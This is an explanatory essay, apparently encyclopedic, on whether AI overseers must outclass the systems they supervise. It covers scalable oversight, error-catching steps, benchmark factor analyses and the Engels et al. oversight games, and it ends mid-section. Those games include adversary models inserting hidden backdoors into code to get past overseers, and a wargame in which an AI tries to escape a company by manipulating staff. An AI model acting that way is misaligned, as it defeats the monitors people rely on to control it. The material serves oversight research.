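# Must an overseer be better than the AI system it oversees at everything?

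## The question and the steps an overseer goes through

Overseeing an AI system means that a person or another program checks what the system produces and decides whether to accept it. This is straightforward when the overseer knows more about the subject than the system does. For cases where the system knows more, researchers study *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as the study of techniques that may let "less capable systems" oversee and control "more capable ones". This description doesn't specify which abilities the weaker overseer still needs, or how much of each.

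A case from codebreaking illustrates the question. In *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809*, Church (2026), an AI engineer who had never broken a cipher, describes how he came to accept the solution of one that had gone unread for 217 years. The text is a military briefing to Napoleon's general Marmont. It survives in a single printed reproduction, which has one line of plain French followed by 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented signs. Church gave the image to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In about six hours of running time, the model transcribed the text, worked out which of its 175 different-looking marks were only variants of one another, searched for letter values that gave plausible French, and identified 29 signs that stood for whole words. A historian of cryptology had already published values for 33 signs, which covered a third of the text, and the model worked out the rest.

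Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). He did not believe the result at first. He said in Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* that he changed his mind because the solution is "mechanically testable", as a wrong key would have almost no chance of producing coherent French that also fits the history. He spent some evenings going over it, then took it to Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo checked the solution and marked the cipher as solved, by Church's account in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026).

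Church is the overseer, the party that accepts or rejects the answer, and GPT-6 Astra is the overseen system. Each has a *capability profile*, a set of levels on many separate skills, such as reading tiny signs off a poor scan, cryptanalysis, French, programming, and the history of the 1809 campaign. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the overseen system and the overseer, either overall or on one named skill. The gap on cryptanalysis was very wide, but Church could still judge the answer.

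### Three claims in one question

"The overseer must be better than the system" can mean at least three things. Here, O(s) is the overseer's level on a skill s, and A(s) is the AI system's level on the same skill.

- The overseer must be better at everything: O(s) > A(s) for every skill s.
- The overseer must be better overall: some total or average of the O(s) exceeds the same total of the A(s), whatever happens on single skills.
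- The overseer must be good enough at certain skills: O(s) reaches a required level t(s) on each skill that the judging calls for, and the other skills do not matter.

Church's case is a counterexample that refutes the general rule that an overseer must be better at everything. But a cipher key is unusually easy to test, so the case does not show that a less capable overseer could do as well on harder jobs.

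People who worry about superintelligence tend to have the "better overall" version in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian, knows of no examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". His remark treats intelligence as a single quantity, though real abilities vary from task to task.

Even if ability were a single quantity, an overseer with more of it than the AI could still misjudge a particular output. *Informed oversight*, a post on how to reward an AI agent for its best effort, gives an example in which the agent earns a reward for a partly filled Sudoku grid if some full solution of the puzzle agrees with it. The agent solves the whole puzzle and submits part of the solution. Even a smarter overseer cannot tell whether that part is right without solving the puzzle, because the overseer has not done the reasoning that the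 agent did. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* discusses a similar example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which an agent must write an original critical essay using a library. A judge who writes better essays than the agent but has not read the library will have trouble telling original work from copied work. The judge lacks information, and more intelligence would be an inefficient way to make up for that.

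Even an overseer that is better than the AI system at everything may not be good enough to oversee it. A six-year-old may beat a four-year-old at every part of chess and still be unable to say whether a move was sound.

Definitions in the research literature do not settle on one of these claims either. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that potentially outperform people on "most skills relevant to the task at hand", so people may still be better at some of them. An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), concerns making good use of limited human oversight, and it can apply even when the overseer lacks only time.

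### A level or a lead

The required level t(s) can behave in two very different ways as AI systems improve.

Sometimes the task sets an absolute level of skill that the overseer needs. For example, checking whether a decoded letter is coherent French takes a certain command of French, and an overseer who has it needs no more if the next model writes better French.

For some skills, the level an overseer needs depends on how skilled the AI system is. A poker player who reads bluffs well enough to beat one opponent may lose to a better bluffer. The same applies to spotting deliberate deception and resisting a skilled persuader. For these skills, the overseer must be better than the system, or at least not trail it by more than some limit g: A(s) − O(s) ≤ g. The limit can be positive where the rules favour the overseer, as when a guard may search every bag and a smuggler gets one attempt. But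 whatever the value of g, the gap will eventually exceed it if the system keeps improving and the overseer does not.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* includes both kinds of requirement in its model of oversight as a game between a weak guard and a strong adversary. A player below a minimum ability cannot play at all (the paper's example is a toddler who struggles to make legal moves in chess). Above that minimum, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two players' skill at the game.

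The distinction between needing an absolute level of ability and needing a lead over the system is not perfectly sharp. A stronger system tends to produce longer and stranger work, so the level an overseer needs can rise with the difficulty of that work. This is still different from a level that rises because the system is trying to get past the overseer.

It also matters whether the overseer is better than the system at anything. Human researchers working with AI in 2026 often still are. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the initial algorithm and a hardness result. The human authors then simplified both, replaced a subroutine, connected the hardness result to earlier work and verified that everything was correct. The model was better at finding the results, but the authors could improve on them, and a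 person who can simplify a proof has usually understood it.

In the other situation, which is the long-run worry, the overseer is weaker on every skill. Oversight would then be impossible if it required the overseer to be better at everything or better overall. If the overseer only has to be good enough at certain skills, oversight is still possible, provided that the necessary levels are absolute or that the procedure gives the overseer a large enough advantage. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes arranging the work so that the supervisor can still judge something that matters. A reviewer who cannot judge every change to a program can still judge the decisions and contracts that each change has to satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. The paper also separates ability from authority. An agent may predict the consequences of a decision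 better than any engineer, but the decision may still belong to the project's owners, who answer for its costs and risks.

### The chain of steps

Judging an output involves several activities, and an overseer can be good at one and bad at another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where an AI tool searches head scans for acute bleeding and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. If the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist has to complete five steps to catch the error.

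1. Look at the output in time. A report that the radiologist opens after the patient has gone home is of little use.
2. Notice that something may be wrong. The report says "normal", as most reports do, and something about the case has to prompt a second look.
3. Check it. The radiologist goes back to the scan and establishes whether the report is right.
4. Know enough of the field to see whether it matters. A faint shadow may be harmless, or it may be the reason to operate.
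5. Hold to the verdict against persuasion. The tool may offer a high confidence score or a fluent explanation, and colleagues may side with it.

Gaube and colleagues divide the process a little differently. In their framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer is able to act and that the action is feasible. Being able to act includes having permission, which skill cannot replace. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing what one needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. Holding to a verdict depends on the last two. How much causal power or epistemic access an overseer needs depends on the context, and none of the four conditions is defined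 by comparison with the machine.

An overseer who fails at any step misses the error, so the chance of catching it is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step. In a made-up example, those chances might be 0.8 for looking in time, then 0.7 for noticing, and 0.9 each for checking, knowing the field and holding firm.

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

This overseer misses about 59 of every 100 wrong outputs, even though no single number looks alarming. Perfect checking, knowledge of the field and firmness would raise the share caught only to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Suppose a second overseer is equally firm but worse at checking and less knowledgeable about the field (0.8 on each). If this overseer looks at nearly everything (0.95) and is more alert (0.9), the share caught is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49, which is higher than the first overseer's. Asking only whether the overseer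 is cleverer than the system is therefore not enough, because extra expertise mostly improves the later steps and the errors may be getting through at the earlier ones.

Looking in time is also the least researched step, at least when there is a lot of output to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how human overseers could keep up when AI systems produce work in bulk, such as by writing the code and running the experiments in AI research.

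The multiplication is exact only if each number is the chance of passing a step *given* that the overseer has passed the earlier ones. Multiplying separately measured averages is valid only if the steps are independent, and they are not. An overseer short of time will tend to look at fewer outputs and may also notice less in each. Gaube and colleagues list insufficient presentation time among the factors that can impede detection. Knowledge of the field also affects more than one step, because it helps an overseer both notice things and weigh them.

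Some errors are also hard at every step. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and an overseer always notices and confirms them. The other half are hard, and the overseer has a 0.6 chance of noticing each one and a 0.6 chance of confirming it once noticed. The average chance at each step is 0.8, which suggests a catch rate of 0.64. The true rate is slightly higher, at (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68. But the overseer catches only 36% of the hard errors, and a system trying to evade the overseer would choose a hard one.

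Adding a second overseer raises the same issue. Two overseers who each catch 41% of errors will together catch about 65% if their misses are unrelated, but still only 41% if they miss the same errors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether whole alignment techniques fail independently or together.

A procedure can also replace a step completely. For example, an overseer who runs the same test on every output no longer has to notice anything.

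### Two ways of being wrong

An overseer makes a *false acceptance* when it approves a wrong output and a *false rejection* when it rejects a right one. The product above covers only false acceptances, which an overseer can eliminate by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, explains that rejecting correct work sends it back for rework, uses up scarce review time and wears away people's trust in the overseer. The paper judges how suspicious an overseer should be by multiplying the rate of each kind of mistake by the harm it does, then adding the two results.

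The proportion of wrong outputs matters too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The overseer from the first example catches about 20 of them. If it also rejects 5% of the 950 correct outputs, it makes about 48 false rejections, more than twice the number of errors it catches.

Another cipher shows how a false acceptance could happen. In *We Have a Winner in the Armstrong Madison Encrypted Letter Contest* (2025), AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers, announced that a member had decrypted a letter John Armstrong sent to James Madison in February 1808. The announcement does not mention AI. The evidence was largely that the text reads fluently, suits the period and resembles Armstrong's other letters. Five months later, Tomokiyo wrote in *Decoding Armstrong's Letter Help Wanted* (2025) that a letter of the same date between the same men "remains to be solved". He may not have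 heard of the solution, or AFIO may have accepted a wrong one.

Church also relied on coherence and historical fit, but that test is much stronger for the Marmont letter. AFIO's table gives meanings for 56 code numbers, and the decrypted text is 60 words long. A solver therefore has nearly one free choice per word, and could get smooth diplomatic prose from a wrong key. In the Marmont letter, 155 signs cover 1,300 positions, so each sign appears about eight times on average, and a wrong value will usually spoil the French somewhere else. An overseer has to know how much a test can rule out, as well as how to run it.

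### The main methods

Most proposals for scalable oversight strengthen one or more of the five steps from outside.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who decides which answer is right. Each system is meant to point out the flaws in the other's case, which would help the judge notice them and resist persuasion.

In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions, with no opponent. Researchers use it as the baseline for debate, and they often assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one model gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

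A *critic* is a model that checks another model's answer and points out any errors. It takes over much of the job of noticing errors, but the overseer then has to judge its criticism, which may be mistaken.

*Sandwiching* is a way of testing such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and researchers then score the results using experts or answers known in advance. Bowman and colleagues, who build on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, see the non-experts as stand-ins for people in a future where a capable but untrustworthy system is available and nobody more capable can grade its answers.

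## Whether capability is one quantity or many

Calling one system "more capable overall" than another assumes that many separate skills add up to a single amount. Researchers can now check part of this assumption using the scores of hundreds of AI models on dozens of tests.

### The scale and its critics

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Read strictly, this definition compares performance separately in each domain, so it doesn't require a single scale. In the notation of the previous section, A(s) is far above O(s) for nearly every skill s. An overseer would be better than such a system at almost no skill, whether or not the skills had a common cause.

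Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, treats intelligence as the power to reach goals efficiently across many different domains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and earlier essays. In one of his examples, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and learn to build either. On this view, one underlying ability produces the separate skills, and more of it improves them all. Yudkowsky also drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on it, with the last two almost touching and a lot of empty space beyond Einstein. If the line is accurate, an AI system could quickly go from below the dullest human overseer to above the cleverest at everything, including judging.

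In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler distinguishes intelligence, meaning the ability to learn, from competence at a task. A child learns quickly but can do few tasks well, and a surgeon who stopped learning could still operate. Drexler expected AI development to produce a growing collection of services, each competent at a bounded job such as translating a text or criticising a design. The collection could become superhuman in every field without containing a superintelligent agent, and people could use some services to check others. Companies have since mostly built general models, so his forecast looks doubtful, but the distinction between learning and competence doesn't depend on it.

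A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability, like footballing ability, has no natural unit. Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no natural way to measure the two gaps. Running speed has a unit, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

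This affects the limit g from the previous section, because a limit on how far an overseer may trail the system needs a scale on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. With only an ordering, an overseer can know that it is behind but not whether it is too far behind. (Chess-style ratings have such a unit, based on the chance of winning, but they only measure success against opponents.) The essay is less critical of the ordering itself, and accepts that a single axis describes AI models fairly well.

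### Looking for a common factor

The evidence for that axis comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that produce a score. The usual tool for analysing these scores is principal component analysis. On a graph of two benchmarks, each model is a dot, with one score plotted across and the other plotted upwards. If the dots form a round cloud, knowing a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other. If they form a narrow diagonal band, a model's position along the band captures nearly all the information in both scores. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to that, and so on, for any number of benchmarks. The first component is a weighted sum of the scores, and its share of the variance is the portion of the differences between models that this sum accounts for.

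A simple case shows what the percentages mean. If k benchmarks all have the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For 12 unrelated benchmarks (r = 0) this gives 1/12, or about 8%. For 12 benchmarks with r = 0.79 it gives 81%.

Real leaderboards look much more like the second case. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 of its benchmarks in July 2026. Each entry is one model at one reasoning setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In random data of the same shape, that share would rarely exceed 15%.

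Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of the benchmarks it follows. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The median is only modestly higher for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, than for pairs from different categories (0.79 versus 0.68).

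These figures are higher than the ones psychologists get for people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that the first principal component explains 90% of the variance for 19 AI models on five benchmarks, compared with typically 40 to 60% in human test batteries. Krakauer also distinguishes the statistical claim that scores rise and fall together from the causal claim that a single capacity makes them do so. A principal component is evidence only for the statistical claim.

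Epoch AI turns the common factor into a published number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is large if the benchmark separates slightly weaker models sharply from slightly stronger ones. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)),

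where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Because the benchmarks share some models, the method can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible pairings.

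The index uses one number for simplicity, though its creators write that capability "of course" cannot be cleanly captured by one. Its units also depend partly on the method, because the S-shaped curve it uses makes going from 27% to 50% one unit and going from 50% to 88% two. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other curves can fit the benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. So the index orders models reasonably well, but it gives weaker grounds for saying that one gap is twice another.

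### What the single number leaves out

When models are close, even their ranking depends on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing one of them to review the other's code would pick Astra based on the full index but Fable based on the software version.

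Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns systematically. In the data behind the index, the first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. The second component had only borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weight to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to some vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness".

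Epoch AI compares two explanations of the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers fund work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat better evidence, but it isn't decisive because training in one field may still help in others.

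The largest apparent conflict with the single-axis picture comes from agents, models that act through software over many steps. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) combined results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks covering programming, research, office work, web navigation and software tool use. They ranked the models on each benchmark and ran a principal component analysis on the ranks. The first component explained only 25.0 to 33.5% of the variance, depending on the minimum number of models required to include a benchmark. Explaining 80% took four to eight components.

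| Study | Models and tests | Share expected if tests were unrelated | Share on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 20% | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 8% | 79.4% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by group | 55 models, 5 groups of benchmarks | 20% | 54.8% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by benchmark | 162 to 169 models, 9 to 28 benchmarks | 4 to 11% | 25.0 to 33.5% |

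Part of the difference comes from how many generations of models a study includes. A model from 2019 loses to a model from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample containing both will show high correlations between tests whether capability is one quantity or many. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no drop. When Krakauer divided models into generations, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The last group contained only four models, so adding a few more could easily change that figure.

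The common factor is most informative for oversight when the overseer and the system it oversees are far apart in capability. An old model supervising a new one will probably score lower on nearly every benchmark. When the two models come from the same generation, their specialities matter more, and either may be better at the skill the check requires.

Agents' scores also vary with the kind of task. Krsteski and colleagues averaged the best result on each task by any available agent and got 0.97 for tool use, 0.80 for programming and 0.57 for office work. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that turns a model's text into actions, and a poor scaffold can lower a model's score on one benchmark without affecting another. Yet four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or other multi-step jobs, and they did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu predicted each of these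 four from the remaining benchmarks, a single average explained 77% of the variance and a set of three factors explained 81%. The three factors lost this advantage when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

Averaging also hides differences. When Krsteski and colleagues combined their benchmarks into five groups, the first component's share of the variance rose to 54.8%, partly because the quirks of single benchmarks cancel out and partly because five scores can vary in fewer ways. Comparing models on single questions reveals more disagreement. Krsteski and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same overall accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66% of individual items. An overseer judges individual outputs, so an equally capable model can be a useful checker if it makes mistakes on different items.

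Missing data may explain more of the low figure than any of this. Most models in the agent corpus took only a few of the benchmarks, and the analysis fills each gap with an average rank. Given the number of agents listed for each benchmark, real results can fill less than a quarter of the cells in the largest table (169 models by 28 benchmarks). Filling the rest with averages weakens correlations. If only a fraction p of each column is real and the gaps fall at random, a true correlation of r shrinks to about p × r. With 28 benchmarks, r = 0.79 and p = 0.22, the formula above gives a first component of about 20%, compared with 80% for a full table. This calculation is rough because the real gaps are not random, but a strong common factor could still produce a figure as low as the published one. A single ranking of 74 models drawn from the same corpus also has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's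 index.

So the agent corpus doesn't refute the common factor. The factor is a real statistical pattern among AI models, and it is strongest across models of different generations. But it leaves out differences that can determine which of two similar models is better at a given job.

### Measuring unevenness against people

All these analyses compare AI models with one another. *Jaggedness*, by contrast, describes how widely a system's strengths and weaknesses vary relative to human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate it.

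They first convert the model's result x on each task into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − human average) / human standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another on the task. A score of 0 is average human performance, and 1 is one standard deviation better. To stop one extreme result from dominating, they cut scores off at a limit such as 3 and −3. The full set of scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the scores within that profile:

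J = √( average of (z − mean z)² ).

The example uses two tasks. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 15 problems, of which contestants solve 6.24 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13.20, so its score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8. The model got 41%, so its score is −1.02. The mean of the two scores is 0.49 and each lies about 1.50 from it, so J = 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the difference between the scores. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is 0.91.

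By this measure the newer model is both better and smoother. But Morris and colleagues present the two tasks only to illustrate the method, and the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks and of the people used for comparison. The maths baseline comes from contestants, who are unusually good at maths. If the baseline came from ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cut-off of 3 in maths, and the indices would be about 2.01 and 1.26.

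The tests also have maximum scores. A model that solved every AIME problem would score only 2.50, and one that solved every puzzle would score 1.57. Any model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities really were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the top in maths, so most of the room for improvement was in the puzzles, and the index was likely to fall.

A high index also does not mean that the system has a weakness people could use. Gemini 3 Pro is still jagged, with an index of 0.91, but both of its scores are above the human average it was compared with. A system that scored 3 on one skill and 1 on another would have J = 1 and be better than the average person at both. A system two standard deviations better than the average person at everything would have an index of 0. The index does not show which skills are low or whether any are below the overseer's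 own, so an overseer needs the system's score on each skill.

Morris and colleagues believe that AI models' abilities will probably remain uneven. They also describe the opposing view, that unevenness is a passing stage and a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning to remove its weak spots. If each ability takes separate work, as in one of the two worlds Epoch AI describes, abilities will stay uneven for as long as developers invest unevenly. Neither outcome guarantees that people keep an advantage, because even an uneven system's weakest ability can rise above human level.

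### Are people on the same axis?

A factor found among AI models describes how those models differ from one another, but people don't necessarily fit on the same scale. The index formula allows a direct test. The predicted score rises with C on any benchmark with a positive slope, so if a person and a model share the scale, the one with the higher C should do better on every such benchmark, apart from noise.

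People and models break this rule by wide margins. On the visual puzzles, the average person scored 64.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled people from outside the field get about 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best models get about 95%. A single capability score for people and another for models cannot reproduce both results.

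One response is to add axes. An extension of Epoch's method from August 2026 gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Its axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. By late summer 2026, the leading models were above every human group on scientific knowledge. On long practical tasks they were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed average adults but were still behind experts. (The older tests say little, because nobody has run most of them on recent models.)

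The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does, but its placement of people is less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and fitting them gives a single set of axes only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of ten runs put the human groups in noticeably different places. The "scientific knowledge" axis also reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. The exact positions may well change, but the conclusion that people lead in some areas and models in others doesn't depend on them.

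People and models can also find different parts of the same task difficult. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests from clinical psychology, and gave small groups of people several of the same tests. In one, the test-taker must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. People's difficulty was mostly in remembering where they had looked, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models had this record from the start, but several still did very badly when the boxes were shown as a picture. Only two of the ten, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, resembled people in what they found hard. This result is suggestive at best, because only 11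 people took this test and the models are no longer the newest.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of an imaginary bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision but "atrocious biosonar". AI's abilities likewise look uneven when the list of skills is based on humans, and human abilities would look uneven if the list were based on AI.

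"Better overall" therefore has no fixed meaning when a person oversees a model. Suppose a person scores 8 on puzzles and 3 on science, and a model scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the model comes out ahead, 14 to 11. If puzzles count three times as much, the person comes out ahead, 27 to 24. For oversight, it makes sense to weight skills by how much they matter for checking the model's work, which leads back to requiring a certain level of each relevant skill.

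### Does judging improve along with everything else?

Judging someone else's work is the skill that matters most for oversight, but few of the benchmarks in these analyses test it. Almost all of them score what a model produces, so the common factor is weak evidence of how well a model judges. In Epoch AI's deep world, judging would improve automatically as models became more capable. In the contingent world, a developer might have to train for it separately, and a model could be near the top of the index and still be a poor overseer. Finding out which world we are in would take experiments that test judging directly.

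Benchmarks are also biased in what they include. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that they often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards them. A benchmark index therefore has the least data on tasks that are hard to grade, which is where oversight is most difficult.

Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held the results to the standard they expect of human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round a month later, in which none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the results suggest that a leading index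 score is weak evidence of ability on work that is hard to grade, and judging other people's work is often hard to grade.

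## Rating overseer and overseen on one scale

Despite its weaknesses, a single capability score is a natural basis for forecasting how far an AI system can get ahead of its overseer before the overseer loses control of it. The most explicit attempt at such a forecast is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Engels and three colleagues at MIT. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop misbehavior by an overseen model, the "Houdini", that actively works against it. From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed at a given capability gap.

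### Two kinds of 400-point gap

The calculation uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is O and the adversary's is A, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O) / 400)).

If the overseer and the system it oversees have equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. If the overseer is 400 points behind, its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At 200 points behind it is 24%, and at 800 points behind it is 1%. The chance depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change it.

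Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model that is good at deceiving may be bad at detecting deception. They chose the ratings that best reproduced the win rates between all pairs of models.

The third rating, for general ability, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A player rated 400 points lower at the game itself always has a 9% chance of winning, but a player rated 400 points lower in general ability could have almost any chance, depending on how general ability translates into skill at that game.

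### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

The paper assumes that this translation has three stages. Below some general rating g₁, a model cannot really play, and its skill stays at a low level. Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂ there is nothing left to learn, and skill stays flat again. With g for general ability, the formula for the middle stage is

game rating = lowest game rating + m × (g − g₁).

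The slope m is the number of game points a model gains for each general point. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 general points gains 50 game points.

Engels and colleagues first tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed all three stages. The weakest models often produced illegal moves, ratings rose steadily across the middle ones, and the best all played about equally well.

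Once both players have reached the ceiling, a larger gap in general ability makes no difference. A first player who knows the trick beats even a vastly more intelligent opponent, so the game is unfair to the second player even when both play perfectly. An overseer in a game with a ceiling therefore needs enough skill to reach it and rules that favour the overseer's side.

### The four oversight games

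In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as overseers and try to identify the one player who is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia kills a villager each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. Both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster.

In the debate game, the overseer was the judge, who had to decide after three rounds without seeing the source text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings hardly changed. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, though the results on one were noisier. On a fourth set, both judges' and debaters' ratings changed little with general ability. Only 20 questions were used from each set.

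In the code game, the adversary altered a correct program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong result on one input the adversary chose. The overseer read the program and decided whether it contained such a backdoor. Overseers started with an advantage, and even the strongest adversaries barely won half their games against the weakest overseers. But the adversaries' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' ratings barely changed.

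The wargame was a five-month story about an AI trying to escape from a company. Every month, the AI and its monitor each sent five planned actions to a third model, the narrator, which described what happened. At the end, the narrator decided whether the AI had escaped. The monitors' ratings rose with general ability, while the ratings of the AIs trying to escape stayed mostly flat. The narrator's habits may have affected the results. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in about 12% of the stories, usually as the person the AI tried to manipulate.

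The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* gives the estimated success rates for an overseer 400 general points behind its adversary.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
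| Hidden flaws in code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7% for debate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. Debate therefore helps the judge very little, even though it looks clearly better than the alternatives.

### Why the same gap gives different results

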